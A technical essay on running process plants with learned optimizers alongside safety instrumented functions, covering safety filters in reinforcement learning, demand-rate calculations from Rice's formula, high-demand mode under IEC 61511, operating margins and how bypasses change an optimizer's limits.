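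*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a learner may need the penalty. It studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many different requests then produce the same executed action and the same reward, which the paper calls action aliasing. If the filter turns requests of 70% and 100% into 60%, the learner gets no sign that 70% was closer to acceptable. A penalty that grows with the correction restores this information. In tests of one algorithm, such penalties clearly improved results on a pendulum and a drone, helped slightly in managing a building's temperature and electricity cost, and slightly worsened navigation around obstacles. With some settings, a larger penalty made the pendulum results much worse.

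A learner can rely on overrides for most of its actions. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner normally chooses both a control action and the time until the next one. When the experimenters fixed the timing in a pendulum task, the run-time assurance system intervened on 80.6% of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that frequent interventions create a mismatch between the actions the learner uses to update its policy and those the system executes. Its training method adds a term that moves the policy closer to what the safety filter would allow.

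The most optimistic result is a proof by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, that training inside a safety filter need not reduce final performance. They treat the filter as part of the environment. Any policy that is optimal in that environment, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. In their experiments with a simulated car, one type of filter prevented every violation, and the trained policies scored at least as well as those from two standard methods.

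The proof assumes that the filter never changes and intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe region. A SIF meets neither condition. It can trip on a failed transmitter, it shuts down equipment that a smaller correction might have kept running, and a bypass changes its behaviour. The proof also does not penalize interventions themselves, so a policy that triggers the filter constantly can be optimal. A learner can still treat a SIF as part of its environment, but the reward has to include the cost of a trip.

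### Plants where trips are rare and costly

These experiments produce many overrides in a short time, while a well-run unit may go months without a trip. In the worked example, if pushing trips the unit with probability *p*, it beats holding back unless a trip costs more than (3 − 10*p*)/*p*. This break-even cost is 5 when *p* is one in five and 2,990 when it is one in a thousand. When trips are rare, it roughly equals the total extra profit from pushing between trips.

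Even with the right cost, the learner may not have enough data. Suppose a push earns 10 when it causes no trip, and one push in a thousand causes a trip that costs 10,000, so pushing earns about zero on average. A thousand pushes have a 37% chance of including no trip, in which case pushing appears to earn 10 per push. If they include two trips, it appears to lose 10 per push.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports training on a simulated chemical production plant. The penalty for unsafe states started at 100 and was doubled until safety began to get worse, which led to a penalty of 25,600. At that level, a single very unsafe run could distort the average performance. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses a penalty of 1,000 for a runaway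 condition in a simulated polymerization reactor. Both figures depend on the scale of the other rewards, so a plant can't simply copy them.

Bloor and colleagues note that limits on the average number of violations suit learning algorithms but are typically insufficient for engineering systems. A policy can satisfy such a limit and still cause an occasional disaster.

Penalties based on the size of a correction also work poorly for a latched trip. If the SIF holds the steam at zero for an hour, every request above zero incurs a penalty, even a 50% request that would be right in normal operation. If the policy's inputs don't include the trip status, it may learn to request little steam whenever the pressure is low. A single penalty covering the trip and its outage avoids this.

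The practical way to give an optimizer enough trips to learn from is to train it on a simulator that includes the SIS, with its trip points, latches, reset conditions and realistic outages. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for batch processes in which a policy trains first on an approximate model and then on the real process. An optimizer could learn about trips in the first stage, but the second might contain none. Engineers would then have to keep simulated trips in the training data, or further training could gradually erase what the policy had learned from them.

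## How much more often is a safety function needed when the plant runs closer to its trip point?

A small move towards a trip point can multiply the demands on a safety function many times over. If the pressure in the benchmark column fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.07 bar, raising the pressure setpoint from 1.00 to 1.07 bar would increase demands on the high-pressure SIF from one in about 30 years to almost three a year. The SIF would stop most of these excursions, but each one would shut the column down and give the SIF another chance to fail.

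### Why optimizers run close to limits

When profit rises steadily with some variable, the most profitable value is the highest one allowed. Suppose the condenser limits the column's throughput. At a higher pressure the vapour condenses at a higher temperature, so the same cooling water can condense more of it. An optimizer that maximizes throughput will tend to raise the pressure setpoint to 1.12 bar, the highest value it is allowed to request.

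Control engineers call such a limit an active constraint, meaning the plant runs most economically when held at that limit. Skogestad (2026) gives the example of a gas well that feeds a separator in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*. Opening the feed valve raises production until either the well pressure falls to 170 bar, below which the reservoir may be damaged, or the gas compressor reaches full speed. Production is highest at whichever limit the plant reaches first. Skogestad's controllers are ordinary PID loops joined by simple selectors, so learned optimizers are not the only controllers that run plants at their limits.

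Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* that it is often best to operate at or near limits on temperature, pressure or concentration, and that learning methods are prone to break these limits because they explore. The best operating point can also lie where several limits meet. In an example from *ARRTOC* (2023), three limits meet at that point, and disturbances in the control loops make it hard to satisfy them all at once.

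Engineers usually constrain the optimizer with a limit below the trip point, such as 1.12 bar, and the number of demands on the safety function depends on how they chose that limit.

### From margin to demand rate

Even when every device is healthy, the pressure fluctuates around its setpoint, and each time it rises through the trip point it creates a demand. In 1944, Stephen Rice published a formula for the average number of such crossings. During a short time *dt*, a signal rising at speed *v* crosses a level if it starts less than *v·dt* below that level. The crossing rate is therefore *v* times the probability density of being at the level with speed *v*, integrated over all positive speeds.

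The integral is simple for a Gaussian signal, one that follows a normal distribution with a constant average and spread. At any instant, the value of such a signal and its speed are independent, and the result is

demand rate = *ν*₀ · exp(−*m*²/2*σ*²)

Here *m* is the margin, *σ* is the standard deviation of the pressure, and *ν*₀ is the rate at which the pressure rises through its average. This rate equals the standard deviation of the pressure's speed of change divided by 2π*σ*, but engineers can count the crossings in plant data instead.

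Suppose *ν*₀ is once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and *σ* is 0.07 bar, which makes the normal margin exactly 5*σ*. The benchmark's pressure is much steadier than this.

| Setpoint | Margin | Margin in *σ* | Demands per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 bar | 0.350 bar | 5 | 0.033 |
| 1.035 bar | 0.315 bar | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| 1.070 bar | 0.280 bar | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1.120 bar | 0.230 bar | 3.3 | 40 |

The first step of 0.035 bar multiplies the demand rate by 11 and the second by 8. Together they use a fifth of the margin and raise the rate 90-fold. At the highest permitted setpoint, the column would trip about every nine days. Operators would lower the setpoint well within a year, or might be tempted to bypass the SIF.

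### From demands to accidents

When demands are rare, the accident frequency is roughly the demand rate times the PFD. In *TPK4120*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Vatn (2022) derives the PFD from the rate *λ* at which a SIF fails without anyone noticing. The probability that the SIF has failed by time *t* after a proof test is about *λt*, and the PFD is the average of this probability over a test interval *T*, or *λT*/2. With *λ* at 0.02 a year and yearly tests, the PFD is 0.01, the same as in Goteti's example.

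For 2.9 demands a year, this calculation gives 0.029 accidents a year, which is too high. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows the problem with an extreme case. A SIF that fails once in 25 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.02. With 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two accidents a year. But an accident requires a failed SIF, and this one fails only once in 25 years.

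The correct calculation starts from the failure. Suppose the SIF fails at some moment between two tests, with a time *r* left until the next one. An accident follows if at least one demand arrives in that time, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−*Dr*) for a demand rate *D*. The failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so averaging over *r* from 0 to *T* gives

accident frequency = *λ*[1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)]

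This formula counts at most one accident per failure because it assumes people repair the SIF afterwards. When *DT* is small, the bracket is close to *DT*/2 and the formula reduces to demand rate times PFD. When *DT* is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident frequency approaches *λ*.

| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD | Corrected accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
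| 0.033 | 0.00033 | 0.00032 | 3,100 years |
| 0.35 | 0.0035 | 0.0031 | 320 years |
| 2.9 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 74 years |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.019 | 51 years |

King uses a slightly simpler expression, *λ*(1 − e^(−*DT*/2)), which replaces the varying time until the next test with its average. At 2.9 demands a year, it gives 0.015 accidents a year. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* calls this expression the Henley–Kumamoto equation and notes that it appears in an IEC technical report. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024), in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*, also derive a single formula for all demand rates.

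Although the accident rate has an upper limit, raising the setpoint from 1.00 to 1.07 bar still makes accidents 42 times as frequent. Near the limit, almost every failure of the SIF leads to an accident, because a demand arrives before the next proof test. More frequent testing also helps less as demands increase. At 0.033 demands a year, switching from yearly to monthly tests would cut accidents to about a twelfth. At 40 demands a year, it would only cut them from 0.019 to 0.014 accidents a year.

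A SIF with redundant channels behaves less predictably. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) simulated a SIF with two channels, either of which could act alone. With long test intervals, the accident rate first rose as demands became more frequent, then fell, then rose again. It fell because each demand also tested the SIF and could reveal a failed channel before the other one failed. But a trip with one failed channel looks like a success, so the plant gains this benefit only if someone checks each component afterwards and records the result.

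### Low-demand and high-demand mode

IEC 61511 classifies safety instrumented functions (SIFs) by how often the process needs them. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) puts a SIF in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the SIF keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The standard measures a low-demand SIF by its probability of failure on demand (PFD) and a continuous one by its frequency of dangerous failures. It permits either measure for high-demand mode but gives no guidance on how to choose.

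Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, writes that the distinction between low-demand and high-demand modes, drawn at one demand a year, "seems somewhat arbitrary" and proposes one general expression for both. British guidance from HSE also limits the simple PFD equations to cases where demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. For a SIF tested every five years, the limit is 0.4 demands a year. Lundteigen and colleagues trace this condition to the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 and call it outdated, but it is a useful warning that *DT* matters as well as *D*.

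The mode also affects what hardware the standard requires. The standard grades SIFs by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most reliable. A SIL 2 function may rely on a single transmitter and a single valve in low-demand mode, but in high-demand mode it has to keep working after any one device fails. An optimizer that raised the demands on a SIL 2 function with a single transmitter and valve from 0.35 to 2.9 a year could therefore make its design inadequate under the standard, even if nobody changed the SIS.

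Using the low-demand formula in high-demand mode also makes the requirements too strict. Lundteigen and colleagues consider a gas-relief system in which a mechanical device backs up the SIF. With two demands a year, the SIF needs a PFD of 0.005 and 3.6 proof tests a year. With 20 demands, the PFD calculation gives 0.0005 and 36 tests, which would wear out the equipment. They suggest crediting successful responses to real demands alongside regular tests. In a similar case with 22 demands a year, King finds that the low-demand method gives SIL 2 although SIL 1 is enough.

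Using the wrong formula tends to make engineers buy too much protection, but assuming too low a demand rate can leave them with too little. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from the functional safety consultancy exida, points out that the assumed rate is a theoretical prediction that companies cannot check before the plant runs. If the real rate is higher, accidents can happen nearly ten times as often as is tolerable, even though the SIF meets its design target. exida recommends that designers never assume fewer than one demand in ten years.

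An optimizer can invalidate a risk assessment years after it was done by moving the plant closer to its trip point. Suppose the original assessment assumed 0.1 demands a year, exida's minimum, for a column that operators kept near 1.00 bar. If an optimizer later holds the column at 1.07 bar, the demand rate rises to 2.9 a year and accidents become 14 times as frequent as the assessment allowed. Proof tests won't reveal this increase, because the SIF still works as designed, with a PFD of 0.01.

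It is hard to say how many SIFs are close to high-demand mode. King collected figures from specialists and concluded that up to 10% of SIFs in the process industries may already be in that mode. The 10% comes from a pharmaceutical plant where one function out of ten was in high-demand mode. Across all five groups in King's table, the count is 8 out of 273, or 3%. These counts don't show how many of the other SIFs an optimizer could push into high-demand mode.

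### Demands caused by faults

Many demands begin with a fault rather than ordinary fluctuation. If *σ* were only 0.011 bar, the largest deviation in the benchmark's test with warmer cooling water, even a setpoint of 1.12 bar would leave a margin of 21*σ*. Fluctuation would then practically never cause a trip, and nearly every demand would come from a fault.

A plant that runs further below its trip point has more time to recover from a fault. If the condenser loses cooling and the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute, it takes 17.5 minutes to go from 1.00 bar to the trip point at 1.35 bar, but only 11.5 minutes from 1.12 bar. Suppose that operators or an automatic system restore the cooling after an average of five minutes, with the exponential distribution that engineers often use for repair times. The chance that they restore it too late to prevent a trip is e^(−17.5/5), or 3%, from 1.00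 bar and 10% from 1.12 bar.

Moving from 1.00 to 1.12 bar therefore triples the demands from this fault. In the earlier example, the same move multiplied the demands from fluctuation by about 1,200. Some faults take hours to repair, and for those, margin only delays the trip.

An operator's time to respond depends more on the alarm setting than on the setpoint. With an alarm at 1.15 bar, the operator has 10 minutes before the trip whether the column was running at 1.00 or 1.12 bar. But in a column with large fluctuations, running at 1.12 bar would set off that alarm constantly. If engineers raise the alarm to 1.25 bar to prevent this, the operator has only 5 minutes. Anyone who widens an optimizer's limits should check the alarm settings at the same time.

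### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The demand rate from Rice's formula for a Gaussian signal is most sensitive to *σ*. In the example with a 5*σ* margin, a *σ* 10% larger than expected raises the rate almost ninefold, while doubling *ν*₀ only doubles it.

In real plants *σ* also varies. Feed changes, rain on an air-cooled condenser and start-ups in neighbouring units all raise it for a time. If *σ* is 0.07 bar for 99% of the year and 0.10 bar for the other 1%, the column has 0.22 demands a year instead of 0.033, and six in every seven of them occur in the 88 hours when *σ* is higher. An engineer who fits *σ* to a calm month, or who deletes upsets from the data as abnormal, will fail to predict most of the demands.

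The upper tail may also be fatter than a normal distribution's, because control gets weaker near the limit. The benchmark's cooling-water valve normally sits about 60% open, so the loop can open it further to correct a rise. If an optimizer loads the column until the valve sits at 95%, the loop can barely correct a further rise, though it can still correct a fall. Running closer to the limit then both reduces the margin and makes upward fluctuations larger.

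Crossings can outnumber trips, because a pressure that hovers at 1.35 bar may cross it several times in a minute, but a latched SIF trips only once. The formula works best when the margin is more than about 2*σ* and the signal moves smoothly. Measurement noise makes a recorded pressure jitter across its average many times an hour, which inflates *ν*₀, so engineers should filter the data about as heavily as the SIF filters its transmitter signal before they count crossings.

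For these reasons, the absolute numbers are not very reliable. An estimate of 0.033 demands a year is extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it. The formula is better for comparing two setpoints, but only for demands caused by fluctuation.

### Does better control allow a smaller margin?

Suppliers and control engineers reply that a better controller reduces *σ*, so the plant can run closer to the limit with the same demand rate. The arithmetic is right. If a new controller halves *σ* to 0.035 bar, a margin of 5*σ* is only 0.175 bar, and the setpoint can rise to 1.175 bar with no extra demands from fluctuation. A faster-acting controller may also make the pressure cross its average more often, but this has little effect on the margin needed. If *ν*₀ quadrupled, the margin would have to grow only from 5*σ* to about 5.3*σ*.

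However, the argument doesn't cover faults. Steadier pressure before the condenser fails doesn't slow the rise afterwards. From 1.175 bar, the pressure reaches the trip point in under 9 minutes instead of 17.5. Cooling still takes an average of five minutes to restore, so the chance of restoring it too late rises from 3% to 17%. If most demands already come from faults, better control gives little reason to cut the margin.

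The plant also depends on the new controller staying in service. If it sheds and the old control returns with its *σ* of 0.07 bar while the setpoint stays at 1.175 bar, the margin is only 2.5*σ*, and the formula gives about one demand a day. Shedding must therefore also return the setpoint to its old value. Lowering the setpoint takes time, so a sudden shed still leaves the column exposed to the higher demand rate for a while.

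The claimed reduction in *σ* may also come from comparing calm periods. A controller can halve *σ* by damping ordinary fluctuations without reducing the rare large upsets that are more likely to cause trips. The best evidence would be a record of the highest pressures in each month before and after installation, with the setpoint unchanged. If the peaks have fallen by as much as *σ* has, the plant can justify using some of the gain to run closer to the trip point, provided it also checks response times after faults.

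### Choosing the back-off

Control engineers use the term back-off for the distance they deliberately keep from a constraint. Rice's formula can be turned round to calculate it from an allowed demand rate *D*:

*m* = *σ*√(2 ln(*ν*₀/*D*))

To keep demands to 0.1 a year, the example column needs a margin of 4.8*σ*, or 0.334 bar. That would limit the optimizer's setpoint to 1.016 bar, below the 1.12 bar that the benchmark permits. The calculation does not include demands caused by faults, so the limit should be lower if faults account for part of the 0.1.

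Other methods choose the back-off by its cost. *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2020) studies a central heating and cooling plant that stores hot and chilled water. The controller keeps a fraction of each tank in reserve, from none to half, and a search over simulated operation looks for the fractions with the lowest annual cost. A reserve that is too large wastes storage, while one that is too small can greatly increase violations.

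Wang and colleagues use an example to show that a fixed margin is hard to choose, and their software instead learns the margin while the process runs. When it predicts a violation, it makes the smallest change to the controller's action that would avoid it. It then adjusts the margin to minimize the combined cost of violations and of operating away from the optimum, and starts learning again if violations cost more than expected. In a simulated antibody process, the software reduced the average cost of violations by more than 60%.

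| Control of the antibody process | Average economic loss |
|---|---|
| Feedback controller only | 1.43 |
| With the added software and no margin | 1.06 |
| With the added software and a margin of 0.1 | 1.28 |

The margin of 0.1 stopped the violations but cost more than it saved. This method suits a limit on product quality, where a violation spoils some product, but not a trip point, because the software would have to cause trips to learn what they cost.

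Reinforcement learning can also work with a limit on the average amount of constraint violation, in what Bloor and colleagues call a constrained Markov decision process. Such a limit can't replace a SIF, but it is an average, like the number of demands assumed in a risk assessment. An average of one event in ten years is hard to estimate, and the learner would need a simulator with realistic upsets to do it.

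An optimizer can use a risk score that grows as a variable moves away from its normal value, instead of a fixed margin. In *Dynamic Risk-based Process Design and Operational Optimization via Multi-Parametric Programming*, Ali, Cai and colleagues (2024) multiply a fault probability by a severity, both calculated from the size of that deviation. They demonstrate the method on the reactor at T2 Laboratories. For the example column, with a normal pressure of 1.00 bar, their equations give a risk score of 0.5 at 1.21 bar, 2.7 at 1.28 bar and 6.2 at the trip point.

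Such a score can make a controller act earlier as the pressure climbs. It is not an annual frequency, so engineers cannot multiply it by a PFD. It also depends on a fixed definition of normal. If engineers recalculated the normal pressure from recent data after an optimizer had raised the setpoint, the score would fall even though the column was closer to a trip.

Comparing earnings with trip costs gives only part of the answer. Suppose each extra 0.01 bar of pressure in the example column brings in $50,000 a year and each trip costs $200,000.

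| Setpoint | Extra production per year | Trips cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 bar | $0 | $7,000 | −$7,000 |
| 1.035 bar | $175,000 | $70,000 | $105,000 |
| 1.070 bar | $350,000 | $588,000 | −$238,000 |

The best setpoint is very close to 1.035 bar. Setting it 0.035 bar lower loses $112,000 a year, while setting it 0.035 bar higher loses $343,000, so it is better to err low when the true value of *σ* is uncertain.

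Even the most profitable setpoint has 0.35 demands a year, 3.5 times the 0.1 assumed in the risk assessment. The cost of lost production alone wouldn't keep the optimizer within that assumption, so the company has to limit the demand rate separately. At 1.016 bar, which meets the assumption, the column would net about $60,000 a year, $45,000 less than at the most profitable setpoint.

### Checking the assumption against real trips

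Once the plant is running, the company can compare the actual trip rate with the assumed demand rate. exida's *Are Your SIS Performance Assumptions Realistic?* (2025) lists demand rates among the assumptions that companies are expected, under IEC 61511, to compare with actual performance.

If demands arrive independently at an average of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in the first year is 9.5%. The chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−0.1)(1 + 0.1), or about 0.5%. Two trips in the first year after an optimizer starts, not counting spurious ones, are therefore strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low. They don't prove that the optimizer is responsible, so the plant should also record the setpoint and the cause of each trip.

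A plant with many SIFs needs a stricter test. If a hundred SIFs each had a true rate of 0.1 trips a year, there would be a 37% chance that at least one tripped two or more times in a year by luck. The total number of trips across the plant is more informative, because the expected total would be ten a year and the chance of twenty or more only about 0.3%.

A year without trips is weak evidence that the trip rate has not risen. If the optimizer had raised it from 0.1 to 0.35 a year, there would still be a 70% chance of no trip in the first year.

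Many companies already have a place to record these counts. API RP 754, the American Petroleum Institute's guide to process safety indicators, has four tiers. The first two count releases of material, and the third covers challenges to the safety systems, including demands on them and excursions beyond safe operating limits. One column that trips three times a year can go unnoticed in a company-wide total, so the count has to be available for each SIF.

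Engineers can detect an increase in demands sooner by counting how often the pressure rises through a level below the trip point. In the example, it should rise through 1.21 bar about 8 times a month at a setpoint of 1.00 bar and 32 times a month at 1.035 bar. Engineers would notice the difference within weeks, probably before the column had tripped at all. They can also use the count to check the Gaussian assumption. If the pressure rises through 1.21 bar far more often than the formula predicts from its *σ*, the estimate of demands at 1.35 bar is probably too low as well.

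## What does the optimizer miss when a safety function is bypassed?

An optimizer without a status signal cannot detect a bypass, because the process measurements stay the same. It therefore cannot tell that an excursion past the trip point, which would normally cause a shutdown, can now cause an accident. If it runs the column slightly closer to the trip point during the bypass, as it is designed to do, one day of bypass can carry more risk than two years of normal operation.

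### Why measurements don't reveal a bypass

An optimizer with no trip signal still has some evidence of a trip, because flows stop. Bypassing the column's high-pressure SIF, however, changes only what would happen at 1.35 bar. Below that pressure, every process reading is equally likely whether the SIF is bypassed or healthy, so more data or a better algorithm can't help the optimizer tell the two apart.

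The optimizer gets evidence of the bypass only if the pressure passes 1.35 bar and the SIF doesn't act. The rate calculated earlier for a setpoint of 1.035 bar, 0.35 demands a year, gives a 0.7% chance of this happening during a week-long bypass. If it does happen, the evidence comes too late for the optimizer to keep the pressure well below 1.35 bar.

The optimizer may get a hint of a bypass from the SIS's own sensors if it receives their readings. Some overrides replace the sensor signal with a fixed value, which appears as a flat line, but a frozen transmitter also produces a flat line. The readings can also be misleading during a proof test, such as the one Lundteigen (2026) describes in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, in which technicians isolate a pressure transmitter from the process and pressurize it to the trip point. The SIS transmitter would then read 1.35 bar while the column was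 at 1.0 bar, and an optimizer that relied on it would cut the steam unnecessarily.

### How much risk a bypass adds

With the SIF in service, the accident rate is roughly the demand rate *D* times the PFD. With the whole SIF bypassed, every demand gets through. For a PFD of 0.01, one day in bypass therefore carries 100 times the risk of an ordinary day. As a share of the risk of a full year in service, that is

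(*D*/365) / (*D* × 0.01) = 1/(365 × 0.01) ≈ 27%

Bypassing a safety instrumented function (SIF) multiplies the risk it protects against by a factor that doesn't depend on the demand rate. The factor is larger for a more reliable SIF. If the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.001, one day in bypass carries as much risk as 2.7 years in service.

The demand rate no longer cancels if the optimizer changes it during the bypass. If it raises the setpoint from 1.035 to 1.07 bar that day, the margin falls from 4.5*σ* to 4*σ* and, by Rice's formula, demands become 8.4 times as frequent. The day then carries 0.27 × 8.4, or about 2.3, years' worth of risk. At 1.12 bar it carries about 31 years' worth, and the pressure has about a 10% chance of passing 1.35 bar that day.

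These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **Demands are rare.** When they are frequent, demand rate times PFD overstates the risk in service, so the bypass is worse by comparison. With yearly proof tests, the corrected formula gives 59% instead of 27% at 2.9 demands a year, and more than five years' worth at 40.
- **The day is otherwise typical.** Maintenance work can itself upset the process, or the plant may choose a calm day for it.
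- **Nothing replaces the SIF.** If a person stands in and fails one time in ten, the 27% falls to 2.7%. A relief valve doesn't change the ratio if it works equally well with and without the bypass.
- **Demands come from fluctuation.** If they all came from the cooling failure described earlier, the higher setpoint would make them only 1.4 times as frequent, and the day would carry 39% of a year's risk instead of 2.3 years' worth.

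*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) uses similar arithmetic to set time limits. Because a PFD is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, Bridges lets a nominal 0.01 rise to 0.03 over the year. The extra 0.02 allows 7.3 days of bypass. He assumes no more than about one demand a year, which he considers true of over 95% of scenarios. He also assumes the demand rate stays the same during the bypass. If an optimizer cut the margin from 4.5*σ* to 4*σ* during that time, it would use up the 7.3-day allowance in about 21 hours.

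### What each kind of bypass means for operating limits

An optimizer can offset some of the lost protection by increasing the margin. The table shows the setpoint that would give the example column the same daily risk from fluctuation as 1.035 bar with a healthy SIF. It assumes the SIF has three pressure transmitters and normally trips when two of them read high.

| State of the SIF | PFD | Setpoint for equal risk |
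|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.010 | 1.035 bar |
| One transmitter bypassed, the other two must agree | 0.029 | 1.02 bar |
| One transmitter bypassed, either of the others can trip | 0.009 | 1.035 bar |
| Whole SIF bypassed, with a person who fails one time in ten | 0.1 | 1.00 bar |
| Whole SIF bypassed, with no substitute | 1 | 0.97 bar |

The transmitter figures come from standard formulas, such as those in PTQ (2024). If each transmitter fails unnoticed at a rate *λ* and technicians test it at intervals *T*, the PFD is (*λT*)² for two-out-of-three voting and *λT* for two transmitters that must agree. With *λ* at 0.02 a year and yearly tests, bypassing one transmitter raises the group's PFD from 0.0004 to 0.02. The real increase is smaller because some faults disable several transmitters at once, which raises the PFD even when none is bypassed. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen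 and Rausand) adds a term for such faults. If they make up 5% of failures, the healthy group's PFD is about 0.0014. The table includes this correction and assigns the remaining 0.0086 to the logic solver and valves.

The way engineers programmed the SIS determines whether the remaining two transmitters must agree. Kenexis argues that a bypassed sensor should count as a vote not to trip, so both of the others must read high for the SIS to trip. Lundteigen lists the alternative, switching to one-out-of-two voting after a fault, among the measures that make a design fail-safe. One-out-of-two voting gives better protection, but it lets a single faulty transmitter shut the column down.

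The voting also affects the pressure at which the SIF trips. If both transmitters must agree and one reads 0.02 bar low, the SIF trips at a true pressure of 1.37 bar. If either can trip it and one reads 0.02 bar high, it trips at 1.33 bar. An optimizer that receives only "one transmitter bypassed" can't calculate its margin correctly, so the status should include the remaining voting.

Some SIFs have only two sensors, either of which can trip the unit. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), some users bypass both at once, while others have a separate bypass for each. Bypassing both disables the whole SIF, and the operating limits should reflect that.

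BP's procedure, excerpted in Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Function Bypass or Override*, waives its usual controls for start-up overrides that reset automatically, because engineers reviewed them during design. These overrides may therefore never appear in the bypass log, so the optimizer needs their status directly from the SIS. An optimizer trained on steady production should normally stay disconnected until the override has cleared. If it has to run during start-up, it needs limits written for start-up.

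A forced output can disable many SIFs at once. If a technician forced the benchmark's reactor heating to stay on, the ten SIFs that stop it would all lose part of their action, even though every sensor and trip point would still be healthy. That is a good reason to allow bypasses only on inputs, as Kenexis usually does. With a bypassed input, operators know which measurement to watch. If a plant forces an output, it should apply the limits for every SIF that uses the equipment, or take the optimizer out of service.

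The optimizer's limits for single bypasses can't simply be combined when two safety functions are bypassed at once. Suppose two independent SIFs protect against the same accident, and each fails on one demand in 100. Both fail on one demand in 10,000. With one bypassed, one demand in 100 goes unprotected, and with both bypassed, every demand does. BP's procedure requires a risk assessment of simultaneous bypasses, and the optimizer's limits should come from that assessment.

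A bypass is especially dangerous if it stays on after the work ends. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to reliability calculations, treats known downtime separately from hidden failures because it assumes that people take extra precautions while they know a function is unavailable. When the work ends, those precautions stop, but the SIF is still off. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass Management System* says operators commonly review all active bypasses at shift handover, so they should find this one at the next handover. If nobody finds it until the next yearly proof test, it lasts half a year on average and carries 50 years' worth of risk.

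The optimizer's tighter limits should stay in force until the safety instrumented system reports that the safety instrumented function is healthy, even if someone has already closed the work permit. The production lost under the tighter limits also gives people a reason to ask why the limits are still in place.

### Don't operators already manage the bypass?

The optimizer may need to be told about a bypass even when operators know about it and have put compensating measures in place. Norwegian petroleum regulations, which Lundteigen quotes, require personnel to know which safety barriers are impaired and to compensate for them. But a compensating measure may work only at the operating point it was designed for, and the optimizer can move the process away from that point.

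Suppose that during the bypass a technician checks the column pressure every ten minutes. If the pressure is above 1.15 bar, the technician closes the steam valve by hand, which takes five minutes. The condenser loses cooling just after a check, and the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute.

| Pressure before the fault | Pressure at the next check | Time left before 1.35 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 bar | 1.20 bar | 7.5 minutes |
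| 1.07 bar | 1.27 bar | 4 minutes |
| 1.12 bar | 1.32 bar | 1.5 minutes |

The measure works at 1.00 bar but not at the two higher pressures, although the technician does exactly the same thing each time.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires compensating measures to come with "associated operation limits (duration, process parameters, etc.)" (clause 16.2.3, reproduced by Steve Elliott of Schneider Electric in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*). The bypass plan for the column should therefore already contain a maximum pressure, which an operator could enter in the optimizer's settings by hand. This may be enough for a plant with a few bypasses a year, but it fails if the operator forgets or a colleague restores the old limit too early.

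Reusing risk assessments makes this more likely. BP's procedure lets staff reuse an approved assessment but requires a review when process changes could affect its assumptions. An optimizer can change the operating point several times an hour without anyone filing a change request, so staff may reuse an assessment written for 1.00 bar when the column is at 1.07 bar.

### Could the signal encourage the optimizer to push?

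A more serious objection is that telling the optimizer about a bypass could make it take more risk. In the earlier cost example, each extra 0.01 bar earns $50,000 a year and each trip costs $200,000. A bypassed SIF can't trip the column, so if the optimizer's objective counts only production and trips, the bypass removes the only penalty for raising the pressure.

| What the objective counts | Best setpoint, SIF in service | Best setpoint, SIF bypassed |
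|---|---|---|
| Production and trips | 1.04 bar | 1.12 bar, the permitted maximum |
| Production, trips and accidents at $50 million each | 1.02 bar | 0.96 bar |

The second row assumes that every demand during the bypass causes an accident. Under the first objective, an optimizer without the bypass signal would stay at 1.04 bar, so adding the signal would make the plant less safe. Under the second objective, the signal makes the optimizer back off.

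The perverse result also occurs only if the optimizer connects the bypass signal with the absence of trips. A predictive controller makes this connection if engineers remove the SIF from its model during a bypass. A reinforcement-learning policy can learn it in a simulator that includes bypasses but does not penalize accidents. If the signal never changed during training, the policy has not learned how to respond to it, and the policy's behaviour during a real bypass is unpredictable.

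Withholding the bypass signal doesn't fully remove the optimizer's incentive to exceed the trip point. If it continues to learn in service, it may exceed that point during a long bypass, receive no trip penalty and learn to underestimate the risk. This matters mainly for SIFs with frequent demands, because with infrequent demands the optimizer would have few such events to learn from.

Adding the cost of accidents to the objective corrects the direction of the incentive, but the cost is hard to estimate and the plant will have almost no accidents to learn from. Fixed limits are more reliable because they work even if the objective is wrong. When the SIF goes into bypass, logic in the DCS can lower the maximum pressure setpoint to the value in the bypass plan, such as 1.00 bar, and reject anything higher. The bypass signal should only ever tighten limits. An optimizer with the wrong objective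 will run at the new maximum for as long as the bypass lasts, so engineers have to choose a pressure that is acceptable for that whole time.

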